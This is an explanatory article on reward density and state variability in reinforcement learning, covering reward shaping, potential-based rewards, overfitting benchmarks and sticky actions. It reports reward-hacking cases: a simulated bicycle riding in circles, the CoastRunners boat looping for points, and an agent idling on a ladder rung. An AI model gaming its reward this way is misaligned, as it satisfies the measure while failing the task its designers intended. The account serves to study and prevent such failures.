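# Reward density and state variability in reinforcement learning environments

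## What reward density and state variability mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts inside an environment, which may be a video game, a physics simulator with a robot in it, a web browser or a repository of code. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The agent learns only from the situations it meets and the rewards that follow, not from examples of correct actions, so what it learns depends heavily on two properties of the environment. Reward density is how often the environment gives informative reward, and over how large a share of possible behavior. State variability is how much the environment's starting states, layouts, dynamics and observations differ across training.

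Designers can set reward density and state variability separately. A racing game may give points every second on a track that never changes, while a language model that repairs software may face a new bug in every attempt and receive a single reward at the end.

### How reward changes behavior

A state is the full condition of the environment at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a board. An observation is the part of the state that the agent sees, which may be all of it. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network that gives each available action a probability. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to an end.

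Training aims to raise the return. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as the sum of the rewards from time t onward, each multiplied by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so quicker solutions earn slightly higher returns. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

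REINFORCE, one of the oldest learning algorithms of this kind, is simple enough to follow step by step. The agent plays an episode, drawing each action at random according to the policy's current probabilities. For every action it took, the algorithm works out which change to the network's parameters would make that action likelier. It weights these changes by the return, adds them up and takes a small step in the resulting direction:

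change in θ ∝ Σ_t G · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π(a_t | s_t) for the probability of the action taken in the state at time t. The effect, in the words of the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is that the algorithm "increases the log-probability of actions that lead to high returns" and lowers it for actions that lead to low ones. (Practical versions usually subtract an average return first, so that a below-average attempt counts as negative.)

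If every attempt earns a return of zero, the step is also zero and the policy doesn't change. The return is also the only measure of quality in the formula, so two policies that earn equal returns on the training episodes count as equally good, however differently they would behave elsewhere. Reward density relates mostly to the first of these facts, and state variability to the second.

### Reward density

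A dense reward arrives at many steps or for partial success, while a sparse reward arrives rarely, often only on full success. Researchers measure reward density in several ways that do not quite agree.

*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) defines reward density as the fraction of possible state sequences of a given length that the environment rewards. It uses sequences because a reward can depend on a series of movements, as when a tennis serve earns a point only if the whole series succeeds. With six usable states and sequences of three different states, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences, so a density of 0.25 means that 30 of them are rewarded.

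*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) counts single transitions instead and shows that the resulting fraction predicts difficulty poorly. Its small example world has 101 transitions, of which 3 reach the goal and give a reward, for a density of about 0.030. Removing four unrewarded transitions raises the density to 3/97, or about 0.031. Yet random exploration reached the goal less often after the removal, presumably because the removed transitions had been useful.

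*An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) gives a definition more closely tied to learning. It calls an environment sparse if an agent choosing actions uniformly at random has almost no chance of reaching a reward. Small changes to such an agent's policy barely change its expected return, so there is little gradient to follow. This definition suits agents that start untrained. A pretrained language model starts well above random play, so the same end-of-task reward can be too sparse for a weak model to learn from but workable for a strong one. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule for language agents: a reward is sparse if it covers only the outcome, and dense if each attempt yields at least three intermediate signals that a program can verify.

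Part of the disagreement arises because people use "sparsity" for two different properties. *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates them. Temporal sparsity is how rarely reward arrives within an episode, and spatial sparsity is how small a share of behavior earns a high reward. Either can occur without the other, and in the model that Vastola and Rajan solve, spatial sparsity causes most of the slowdown in learning.

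Suppose a task requires ten particular actions in a row, with four choices at each step, and the environment gives a reward only for the complete sequence. Random play succeeds once in 4^10 = 1,048,576 attempts on average, and requiring an eleventh action would multiply the number of attempts by four. Theorists call such a task a combination lock, and Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses one to show that simple random exploration can fail disastrously. Under REINFORCE, a failed attempt earns no reward and so adds nothing to the policy update.

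If the environment instead gives a point for each correct action and continues the episode after a mistake, about 94% of random attempts earn some reward. A learner that remembers which choices failed needs at most four attempts, because each attempt tests one option at each of the ten positions. REINFORCE is slower, but it can usually start learning from the first episode.

The per-action reward removes both kinds of sparsity together. A designer could also remove just one:

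- If the environment waits until the end and then pays a tenth of a point for each correct action, reward is still temporally sparse, with one payment per episode. It is no longer spatially sparse, since partly correct attempts earn partial credit. A careful learner can change one action at a time, watch the score, and open the lock within a few dozen attempts.
- If the lock is a single dial with 1,048,576 positions, the verdict comes immediately after the only action. Reward has no delay at all, and random play still succeeds once in 1,048,576 attempts.

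The timing of rewards can also vary while everything else stays fixed. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses a task in which the agent sees ten symbols and must repeat them in reverse order. One version gives a fraction of a point after each correct symbol. The other gives the same total for the same attempt, but only when the episode ends.

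### A dense reward can be wrong, and so can a sparse one

A reward's density is separate from its correctness. A reward is misspecified if an agent can raise it without doing better at the intended task. In chess, a single point for winning is sparse and correct. Points for captured pieces are dense but misspecified, because an agent can collect them while losing the game. If a coding agent earns one point at the end for passing the tests, its reward is sparse, and it is also misspecified if the tests miss the fault. A point for each correct action in the lock is dense and correct.

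Malegaonkar and colleagues tested this difference experimentally. Their agent crosses a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent has to find it by trial and error and remember it. When only success was rewarded, a RetNet (a type of neural network with memory) succeeded in 16% of test episodes. Adding a reward for each step forward along the path raised this to 75%. When the researchers instead rewarded steps back onto tiles the agent already knew, at the same reward density, success fell to 7%, below the level with no extra reward. Success rates for the four other memory networks in the study changed in the same directions.

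The useless rewards were small enough that solving the task remained the best possible policy, but they harmed learning by rewarding the agent for moving around in familiar states. So a reward function can rank the finished behaviors correctly and still guide learning badly. *PC-PG* (2020) contains a harsher case, a combination lock of length H in which each correct step gives a reward of −1/H and a step into a dead end gives 0. Opening the better of two such locks gives a reward of 5, for a total return of about 4, so the right behavior has the highest return. But the early rewards all favor the dead end. PPO, a widely used relative of REINFORCE, solved the task at length 2 and failed at greater lengths.

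Agents learn faster from some helpful dense rewards than from others. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares two reward functions that assign a value to every state. The agent learned much more slowly from the one in which the best action was worth hardly more than the next best, because the difference between those actions was hard to detect.

### State variability

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes variation in terms of contexts. A context is a random seed or a list of settings that determines one instance of the environment, such as a generated level in a game. It stays the same during an episode and may change between episodes. In one example, about self-driving cars, a new location changes the starting state, weather and time of day change the observations, and a new road surface changes how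 the car responds to the wheel.

Randomness can also enter inside an episode. Rajan and colleagues include a setting called transition noise: with a chosen probability, an action leads to a random state instead of the usual one. The main sources of variation are these:

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A robot arm begins in another position |
| Layout | The walls of a maze stand elsewhere |
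| Transitions | A move sometimes fails, or the floor is more slippery |
| Observations | The lighting, colors or camera angle change |
| Rules and tools | A test program reports its results in another format |
| Whole world | The agent works in a website or code repository it has never seen |

Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalog, 76% vary the states and 53% vary the observations, but only 35% vary the dynamics. They attribute this to the work involved, since rearranging objects or recoloring a scene is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

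For language agents, He and colleagues sort variation into three levels. Content variation means new instances in the same setting, such as another bug report for the same repository. Structure variation changes the rules, tools or interfaces. World variation replaces the setting with another repository, app or site. They count a new random seed as a new environment only if it changes the structure. In their measurements, new worlds help most and new content helps least.

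### Overfitting, brittleness and the generalization gap

In a maze that never changes and has a shortest route of 12 moves, one policy might use its observations of the walls to choose each move, while another ignores them and plays a fixed list of 12 moves. Both reach the exit in 12 moves on every episode and earn the same return, so nothing in training favors the policy that uses its observations. A denser reward would not help, because both policies would earn the same reward for each move toward the exit.

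The list fails if one wall moves. It also fails in most episodes when transitions are random: if each move has a one in ten chance of failing, all 12 moves succeed in only 0.9^12, or 28%, of episodes, while a policy that responds to what it observes can correct itself. But random transitions alone don't force an agent to use the wall layout. A table with the right move for each square would recover from every slip and still fail in a new maze. To put the table at a disadvantage, the layout has to change so often that the agent can't store one table per maze. More generally, the environment has to vary in whatever the agent is supposed to respond to.

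The list and the table are both examples of overfitting, which is doing well in the training environments by using methods that don't work in new ones. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that language agents may also overfit by relying on surface patterns if their environments are too similar. A policy is brittle if its performance collapses after a small change that leaves the task the same, such as moving one wall.

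Kirk and colleagues measure overfitting by the generalization gap:

gap = average return on training levels − average return on test levels

An agent that solves 90% of its training levels and 60% of new ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. A small gap doesn't mean that an agent performs well. An agent that acts at random may solve 5% of each and have no gap, so Kirk and colleagues advise looking at test performance first. The gap is also always zero when an agent is tested on its training levels. This was normal practice on older benchmarks such as the Atari games, so a score there could not show whether the agent had memorized a route.

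Which new situations the test contains also matters. In Procgen, a collection of games with computer-generated levels, the standard procedure is to train an agent on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range of levels that the same generator can produce. The test levels are new but of the same kind. Other tests go outside the training range. For example, an agent trained on floors with friction between 0.5 and 1 might be tested on a floor with a friction of 2.

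Testing agents in unseen worlds goes a step further, because the available actions, the rules and the form of the observations may all be different. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that the performance of language agents trained in a few fixed environments often collapses under such changes, and that more data from the same benchmark would not fix this. For instance, an agent may solve every maze from one generator and still fail when a door needs a key. Published scores can mix the two kinds of test. For example, He and colleagues evaluate their coding agents on repositories absent from training, but their web agents on new tasks rather than new sites.

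## 1998 to 2016: rewarding progress toward a goal

### Why designers made rewards dense

Designers made rewards dense mainly because random exploration rarely reaches a distant goal, as in the combination lock. Wiewiora (2011) notes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose initial estimates of future reward are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once.

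Scarce computing time made slow learning a bigger problem in the 1990s. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned only from the result of each game. By 1995 it played close to expert level, but only after more than a million games against itself. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), attributes slow learning partly to such sparse feedback. She also points out that such feedback has a great advantage, because a person only has to specify which states are good or bad and doesn't need to know how to reach them.

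The usual remedy was to add rewards for partial progress. Researchers called this shaping, a term from behavioral psychology. Gullapalli and Barto used it in 1992 to train a robot to press keys, and Mataric used a similar reward in 1994 to train a group of robots to forage. Rewarding progress was easier in games, because many keep a running score that researchers can use as the reward. For robots, designers had to build a reward from whatever they could measure, such as the distance to a target.

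Rewarding every step helps only if the rewards differ. In one standard test, which Randløv also used in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car receives −1 at every step until it reaches the top, so an attempt that almost reached the top receives the same total reward as an equally long one that stayed at the bottom.

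### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then to ride it to a goal. At each step, the agent chose one of nine combinations of turning the handlebars and shifting its weight.

A very sparse reward was enough for learning to balance alone. The agent received −1 when the bicycle fell and 0 at every other step, and it solved the task when it stayed up for 1,000 seconds, or 2.8 kilometers. Every ride began at the same spot. In one run that Randløv shows, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 meters. The agents needed about 500 falls on average to learn.

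An agent could learn to balance from a single penalty because every early attempt ended in a fall, and because discounting made the penalty smaller the later the fall came. With γ = 0.99, a fall after 10 steps lowers the return by 0.90 and a fall after 100 steps lowers it by 0.37, so every extra step upright improves the return.

Riding to the goal offered no such gradient. The goal lay 1,000 meters away, about six minutes at the bicycle's speed, and an agent that falls within 7 meters will never get there by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a reward for riding toward the goal. In their first experiments they didn't penalize the agent for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. (Some later accounts place the circles around the goal instead.) The agent earned reward on the half of each circle where it rode toward the goal and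 lost none on the other half. Circles of a certain radius are also physically very stable on a bicycle, which made this behavior easy to keep up.

Suppose the agent earned one point for each meter it moved toward the goal and lost none for moving away. If it circled the start at a radius of 20 meters, its distance to the goal would vary between 980 and 1,020 meters, so each lap would earn 40 points. Riding straight to the goal would earn 1,000 points, but only once. The agent would match that after 25 laps and could keep earning more.

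Discounting makes circling less attractive but doesn't rule it out. Suppose an agent starts 20 meters from the goal and moves one meter per step, with γ = 0.99. Riding 10 meters forward and 10 meters back forever is worth about 52 points. Riding straight to the goal is worth about 18 points plus the discounted reward for arriving. The agent therefore does better by never arriving, unless the reward for arriving is more than about 42 points before discounting.

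### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell published a way to reward progress without creating profitable loops. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a task with a goal, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives an extra reward on top of the ordinary one:

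F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, this is simply the change in potential. A meter toward the goal earns one point and a meter away costs one, so a lap of the 20-meter circle is worth nothing:

| Extra reward | Riding toward the goal | Riding away | Total per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per meter toward the goal, no charge for retreat | +40 | 0 | +40 |
| Potential-based, γ = 1 | +40 | −40 | 0 |

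The general argument takes only a few lines. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

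γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions can't affect Φ(s₀), because s₀ is the state where the episode starts. The other term shrinks to zero in an endless episode if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. It is also zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. In both cases, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best.

When γ is below 1, shaping can reward an agent for standing still. If γ is 0.99 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in meters, an agent that stays 100 meters away receives 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point at every step. These points give it no reason to stand still, because their discounted sum over an endless episode is 100, and the agent would collect the same discounted total in shaping reward by riding to the goal.

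The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The shaping formula and the learner's objective must use the same γ.
- The potential must depend only on the state. In the original theorem it also stays fixed during training.
- Final states must have the same potential, normally zero. If a time limit stops one ride 900 meters from the goal and another 100 meters from it, the two rides keep different amounts of shaping reward.
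- The learner must maximize the ordinary return. Some training methods for language models rescale each attempt's score against a group of other attempts, which takes them outside the theorem.

As the course notes *Inverse RL* explain, potential-based terms are the only additive bonuses that are safe whatever the environment's transitions are. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular environment.

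The theorem covers which policy is best and leaves open how quickly an agent finds it. Wiewiora made the connection to learning speed clearer with a result about Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state. After a move that earns reward r, the algorithm corrects the entry Q(s,a) by a fraction of the error

r + γ·max Q(s',·) − Q(s,a)

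Adding the shaping reward to r and regrouping the terms gives

r + γ·[Φ(s') + max Q(s',·)] − [Φ(s) + Q(s,a)]

An unshaped learner with Φ added to its initial Q-values has exactly the same error. Given the same experience, the two learners therefore make the same updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between Q-values, as they do under nearly all exploration rules. This kind of shaping therefore acts as an initial estimate of how good each state is, which later experience can overwrite.

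A poor guess can slow learning badly. Estimates that start too low may lead to the exponential search described earlier, while estimates that start too high keep the search polynomial in deterministic environments. The car in the valley benefits from high estimates. If its estimates start at zero and every step gives a reward of −1, each action it tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it explores systematically. A potential equal to minus the straight-line distance to the goal can also mislead an agent, because it rewards the agent for walking into a dead end next to the goal and penalizes it for backing out. The best policy still goes around the wall, but the agent may take a long time to find it.

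The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, because the agent could then identify the best action after a single step. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a recent method in which the agent uses its own current estimates as the potential and revises them as it learns. The method sped up learning in small grid worlds and Atari games.

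According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, several researchers reported faster learning with potential-based shaping, but typically in grid worlds or other systems with few dimensions. Most successful robots had learned from simpler direct bonuses, which, unlike potential-based shaping, can change the best policy.

### The boat that didn't finish the race

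OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known failure of a dense reward in a game. The company trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark because it assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average. This score was higher than any possible by completing the course normally.

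OpenAI calls this a misspecified reward, which seems right. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it preserves whichever policy is best under the existing reward, and the existing reward was the problem. A designer could have corrected the reward without making it sparse, for instance by rewarding the agent for finishing and adding potential-based rewards for progress along the course.

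OpenAI suggested remedies including human demonstrations, occasional human feedback, and training on many similar games so that an agent could infer the usual goal of a racing game. It warned that such an inference could also go wrong, since an agent might learn from many games that leaving the road carries only a small penalty, and then apply this where leaving the road is dangerous. More varied courses might also have broken this trick, which depended on three targets being close together, but the score would still not have measured racing.

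### Paying for the means as well as the end

The bicycle and the boat both earned reward for something that normally leads to success. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, worked out when this does serious damage. They separate a state's reward, which is what it is worth in itself, from its value, which also counts the rewards it leads to. A proxy reward conflates the two if, apart from scale and a constant, it is a mixture of them:

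proxy = (1 − β)·reward + β·value, with β above 0 and at most 1

The main example from Marklund and colleagues has an ordinary state, an intermediate state and a goal. They use symbols, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the agent spends an average of 100 steps in the ordinary state, then passes through the intermediate state for a reward of −1, reaches the goal for a reward of 100, and returns to the ordinary state. A cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. The agent can also stay in the intermediate state forever and receive −1 per step, which is the worst possible outcome.

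Suppose a designer wants to encourage the agent along the way and gives a reward of +2 in the intermediate state instead of −1. A full cycle then earns 102 in 102 steps, or 1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 2 per step. The agent therefore stays, which is the worst it can do under the true reward, even though the bonus was only a fiftieth of the reward for the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a very small β has this effect in their example if the goal is valuable enough and the agent's chances to reach it are rare enough.

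They identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states offer high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. For richer environments, Marklund and colleagues offer illustrations. The most concrete comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018, an agent trained on a reward function learned from human feedback. This function gave high reward for climbing a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely instead of completing the level, which would have ended the game.

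This result fits the 1999 theorem. In the three-state example, rewarding the agent with a state's value each time it is in that state produces the worst outcome. Rewarding it with the change in that value would be potential-based shaping, which would not change the best policy. Both schemes use the same knowledge about which states are promising, and both give a reward at every step.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

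In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people write dense rewards in practice. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Booth and colleagues wanted to know whether a reward tuned this way also works for other learners.

Their test world is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its task is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. A reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true measure of success is 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

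The researchers chose the four numbers from nine possible values and discarded the obviously wrong combinations, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten Q-learning agents with each function and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger. Then they changed one setting of the learner and ranked the functions again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

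| What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm (six pairs) | −0.08 to 0.25 |

The comparison of algorithms used a smaller set of 107 reward functions written by human experts. With one of these functions, the DDQN algorithm averaged about 232,000 steps without hunger, while A2C averaged 107 steps. The gap narrowed in a repeat test with 30 new runs, to roughly 139,000 steps for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C.

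These correlations are low, but they probably reflect two effects. The filter removed only the plainly wrong reward functions, and changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under those that remained. So some functions may have dropped in the ranking because they now rewarded the wrong behavior, and others because the agent learned from them more slowly.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Every available algorithm could learn from the true, sparse reward, but 97% of the participants still shaped the reward. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit, meaning they had earlier tried a function that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms.

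53% of participants submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts. The share of valid functions was 83% with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47% with them in opposite corners. One participant's function gave a reward of 0.5 for each step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. In the easiest layout of that participant's grid, food and water are 3 steps apart, and the agent completes the trip without becoming thirsty 73% of the time. In the hardest layout, they are 9 steps apart, and this falls to 39%, so the agent earns more reward by waiting by the water than by going to eat. A designer who tested this function on a single easy layout would have found nothing wrong with it, so varying the environment can expose faulty rewards as well as overfit policies.

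The most common cause was a misunderstanding of how the agent uses rewards. Most participants (83%) ranked the states from worst to best and assigned rewards in that order, although the agent maximizes the sum of rewards over time. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues recommend using one reward function to define the task and measure success and another to help the agent learn, and tuning the second for each algorithm. Their evidence comes from one very simple environment, and it's unclear how well the percentages would generalize to larger tasks, where designers have more time but also many more reward terms to get wrong.

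### The case for dense rewards

These failures don't show that frequent reward is harmful in itself. Potential-based shaping can give a reward at every step without changing which policy is best, and the helpful and harmful rewards that Malegaonkar and colleagues compared were equally dense.

Well-chosen dense rewards also save a lot of training. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto reported a search for the reward function that led to the best performance in an earlier version of the food-and-water world. The best one was dense and rewarded the agent for quenching its thirst. But this advantage depends on the learning algorithm. For PPO and A2C, two of the four algorithms that Booth and colleagues tested, the best of the 107 functions was the true sparse reward.

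The strongest reason for caution is that every added reward is another assumption about the task, and an agent can repeatedly exploit a wrong one, so it makes sense to ask whether a task needs extra rewards at all. Randløv roughly halved the learning time for balancing the bicycle without changing the reward, by letting the agent form habits. If one action had often followed another in successful riding, the agent became more likely to repeat the pair. The same method didn't help the car in the valley. Later researchers found other ways to learn from sparse rewards, such as treating a failed attempt as a success at whatever it did reach. About twenty years after the original bicycle experiment, Le and Chung used newer algorithms to train a single agent to steer a similar simulated bicycle to its target without shaping.

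## 2013 to 2018: agents that memorize a fixed environment

### Why researchers kept using the same games

Even a correct reward can produce a policy that works in only one setting. During the 2010s, researchers trained many of their best-known agents, for good reasons, in environments that barely changed from one episode to the next.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, into reinforcement learning tasks. The agent sees the screen image, chooses one of 18 joystick actions and receives the change in score as its reward. Other people had designed the games for human players, so researchers could not have tailored them to their own algorithms. The emulator, a program that imitates the console, could run the games at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times normal speed.

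Fixed games also made results comparable. DQN, an algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate Q-values, was the first to reach human-level play in a large share of these games. Other researchers then trained on 200 million frames per game to compare their scores with DQN's. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that this amounts to about 38 days of play at normal speed. At the emulator's top speed, it takes about nine hours, not counting learning time.

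In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) offered Atari games, simulated robots and other tasks in one package, with public scoreboards. They promised a new version number whenever an environment changed, because scores from before and after the change would not be comparable. They knew that algorithms could overfit, but thought that running everyone's code on unseen environments would take a lot of computation. Instead, they asked users to publish their code so that others could judge the results.

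Bellemare and colleagues had proposed a form of testing on unseen games. They tuned their algorithms on five games and evaluated them on 50 others. The agent still trained on each of the 50 games before being evaluated on it, so this procedure could expose settings that suited only the first five games, but not a policy that had memorized its game. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) complained that reinforcement learning research tended to "train on the test set".

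The games differed widely in reward density. Many gave points every few seconds, while Tennis required fairly elaborate play before the first point. But almost every game started in the same state each time and always responded to the same actions in the same way.

### The Brute and sticky actions

The Atari console had no source of random numbers, so repeating a sequence of actions from the start of a game always produced the same score. Some of the researchers who created the Arcade Learning Environment wrote an algorithm called the Brute to exploit this. It stores every sequence of actions and observations so far in a tree. Because the game is deterministic, the Brute needs to try an action only once at a given point to learn exactly what it leads to. It works backward through the tree to find the best sequence, replays it, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better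 one.

In a 2015 comparison, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games, although it had learned nothing about how to play in situations it hadn't met. Machado and colleagues repeated the test on five games with a different procedure, and the Brute beat DQN on two of them.

Their remedy was a rule called sticky actions. At every time step, the environment carries out

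- the action the agent has just chosen, with probability 0.75
- the agent's previous action, with probability 0.25

A list of 20 actions, each different from the one before, has only a 0.75^20, or 0.3%, chance of going through unchanged. Machado and colleagues trained each algorithm for 50 million frames with and without the rule:

| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
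|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while DQN's scores changed by 11% at most.

Other ways of adding randomness had drawbacks. Some researchers began each test with a random number of idle steps, but these steps have no effect in Freeway, and every game is still deterministic after them. Replacing some actions with random ones is harsher than using sticky actions. In Q\*bert, one random move can send the character off the edge of the pyramid, whereas an agent with sticky actions can release the joystick before the edge and will probably be safe.

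Sticky actions became common. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for research, turns them on by default, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used them in all its experiments. In Dopamine's tests, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and its successor Rainbow, but Rainbow still scored higher than DQN.

The rule doesn't always stop replay from working, though. Nichol and colleagues used a similar rule in their benchmark of Sonic the Hedgehog levels. They also wrote JERK, a simple program that ignores the screen and increasingly replays the action sequences with the best average reward. When each algorithm learned every test level from scratch, JERK scored 1,904, more than PPO (1,489) but less than Rainbow (2,749). Nichol and colleagues attribute JERK's score to its perfect memory and its tailored way of exploring. The dense reward probably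 helped too, because Sonic earns points for any progress to the right, so a replay that goes wrong halfway still earns some reward.

### Ten mazes or ten thousand

Like the table of moves described earlier, an agent can recover from the slips that sticky actions cause and still fail in a new level. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) showed this in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using computer-generated mazes, which let them control exactly how much the training levels varied.

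Each maze contains two diamonds worth 1 point each, two harmful objects worth −1 point each, and a key worth 0.1 that ends the episode. The agent loses 0.01 points when it bumps into a wall and 1 point if it hasn't taken the key within 200 steps. The best possible total is therefore 2.1. The three kinds of maze are an empty 9×9 room, a 13×13 room with eight scattered blocks, and a 13×13 room with walls that form tunnels.

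The researchers used A3C, another relative of REINFORCE, to train agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. The reward rules were the same for every group, so differences in test scores reflect the number of training levels. The best agents reached the maximum training reward in all three kinds of maze, regardless of the number of training levels, but their scores on new levels ranged from below zero to nearly perfect.

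Zhang and colleagues also measured how much an agent could memorize when there was no general rule to learn. They flipped the sign of each object's reward with a probability of 0.5 and kept the result fixed for that level. A diamond might be worth 1 point in one level and −1 in the next, and nothing on the map showed which. An agent could do well only by remembering each level. The test levels kept their normal rewards.

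These are the results for the empty room, averaged over the three agents with the best training scores in each group:

| Training levels | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, new levels | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

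The networks could memorize 1,000 arbitrary levels almost perfectly. Yet the same kind of network, trained on 1,000 normal levels, performed nearly as well on new levels as on the ones it was trained on. So the capacity to memorize doesn't by itself stop an agent from generalizing.

Network design also affects how well agents do on new levels. The agents in the table used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the map and so tend to treat a diamond the same way wherever it lies. Fully connected networks lack this tendency, and after training on 100 normal levels they scored 0.9 on new ones, against 1.2 for the convolutional networks. The gap isn't due to convolutional networks having less capacity to memorize. A larger convolutional network memorized more of the 10,000 random levels than the fully connected networks did (1.6 against 1.3) and still scored higher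 on new levels after training on 100 normal ones (1.4 against 0.9).

### Why added randomness missed the problem

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues then tried using the usual kinds of randomness to prevent overfitting and to detect it. To prevent it, they trained agents with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. Random starts raised scores on new levels a little, but in the empty room the agents could still memorize random-reward levels almost perfectly. Combining random starts with sticky actions made it harder to memorize large numbers of levels in the room with blocks, but serious overfitting remained.

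For the test, they took agents trained without added randomness and put them back in their training levels with sticky actions, random starts or both. On average, agents that failed in new levels still scored well. Individual agents show why:

| Agent's training | Training maze with sticky actions | Training maze from a distant start | New mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
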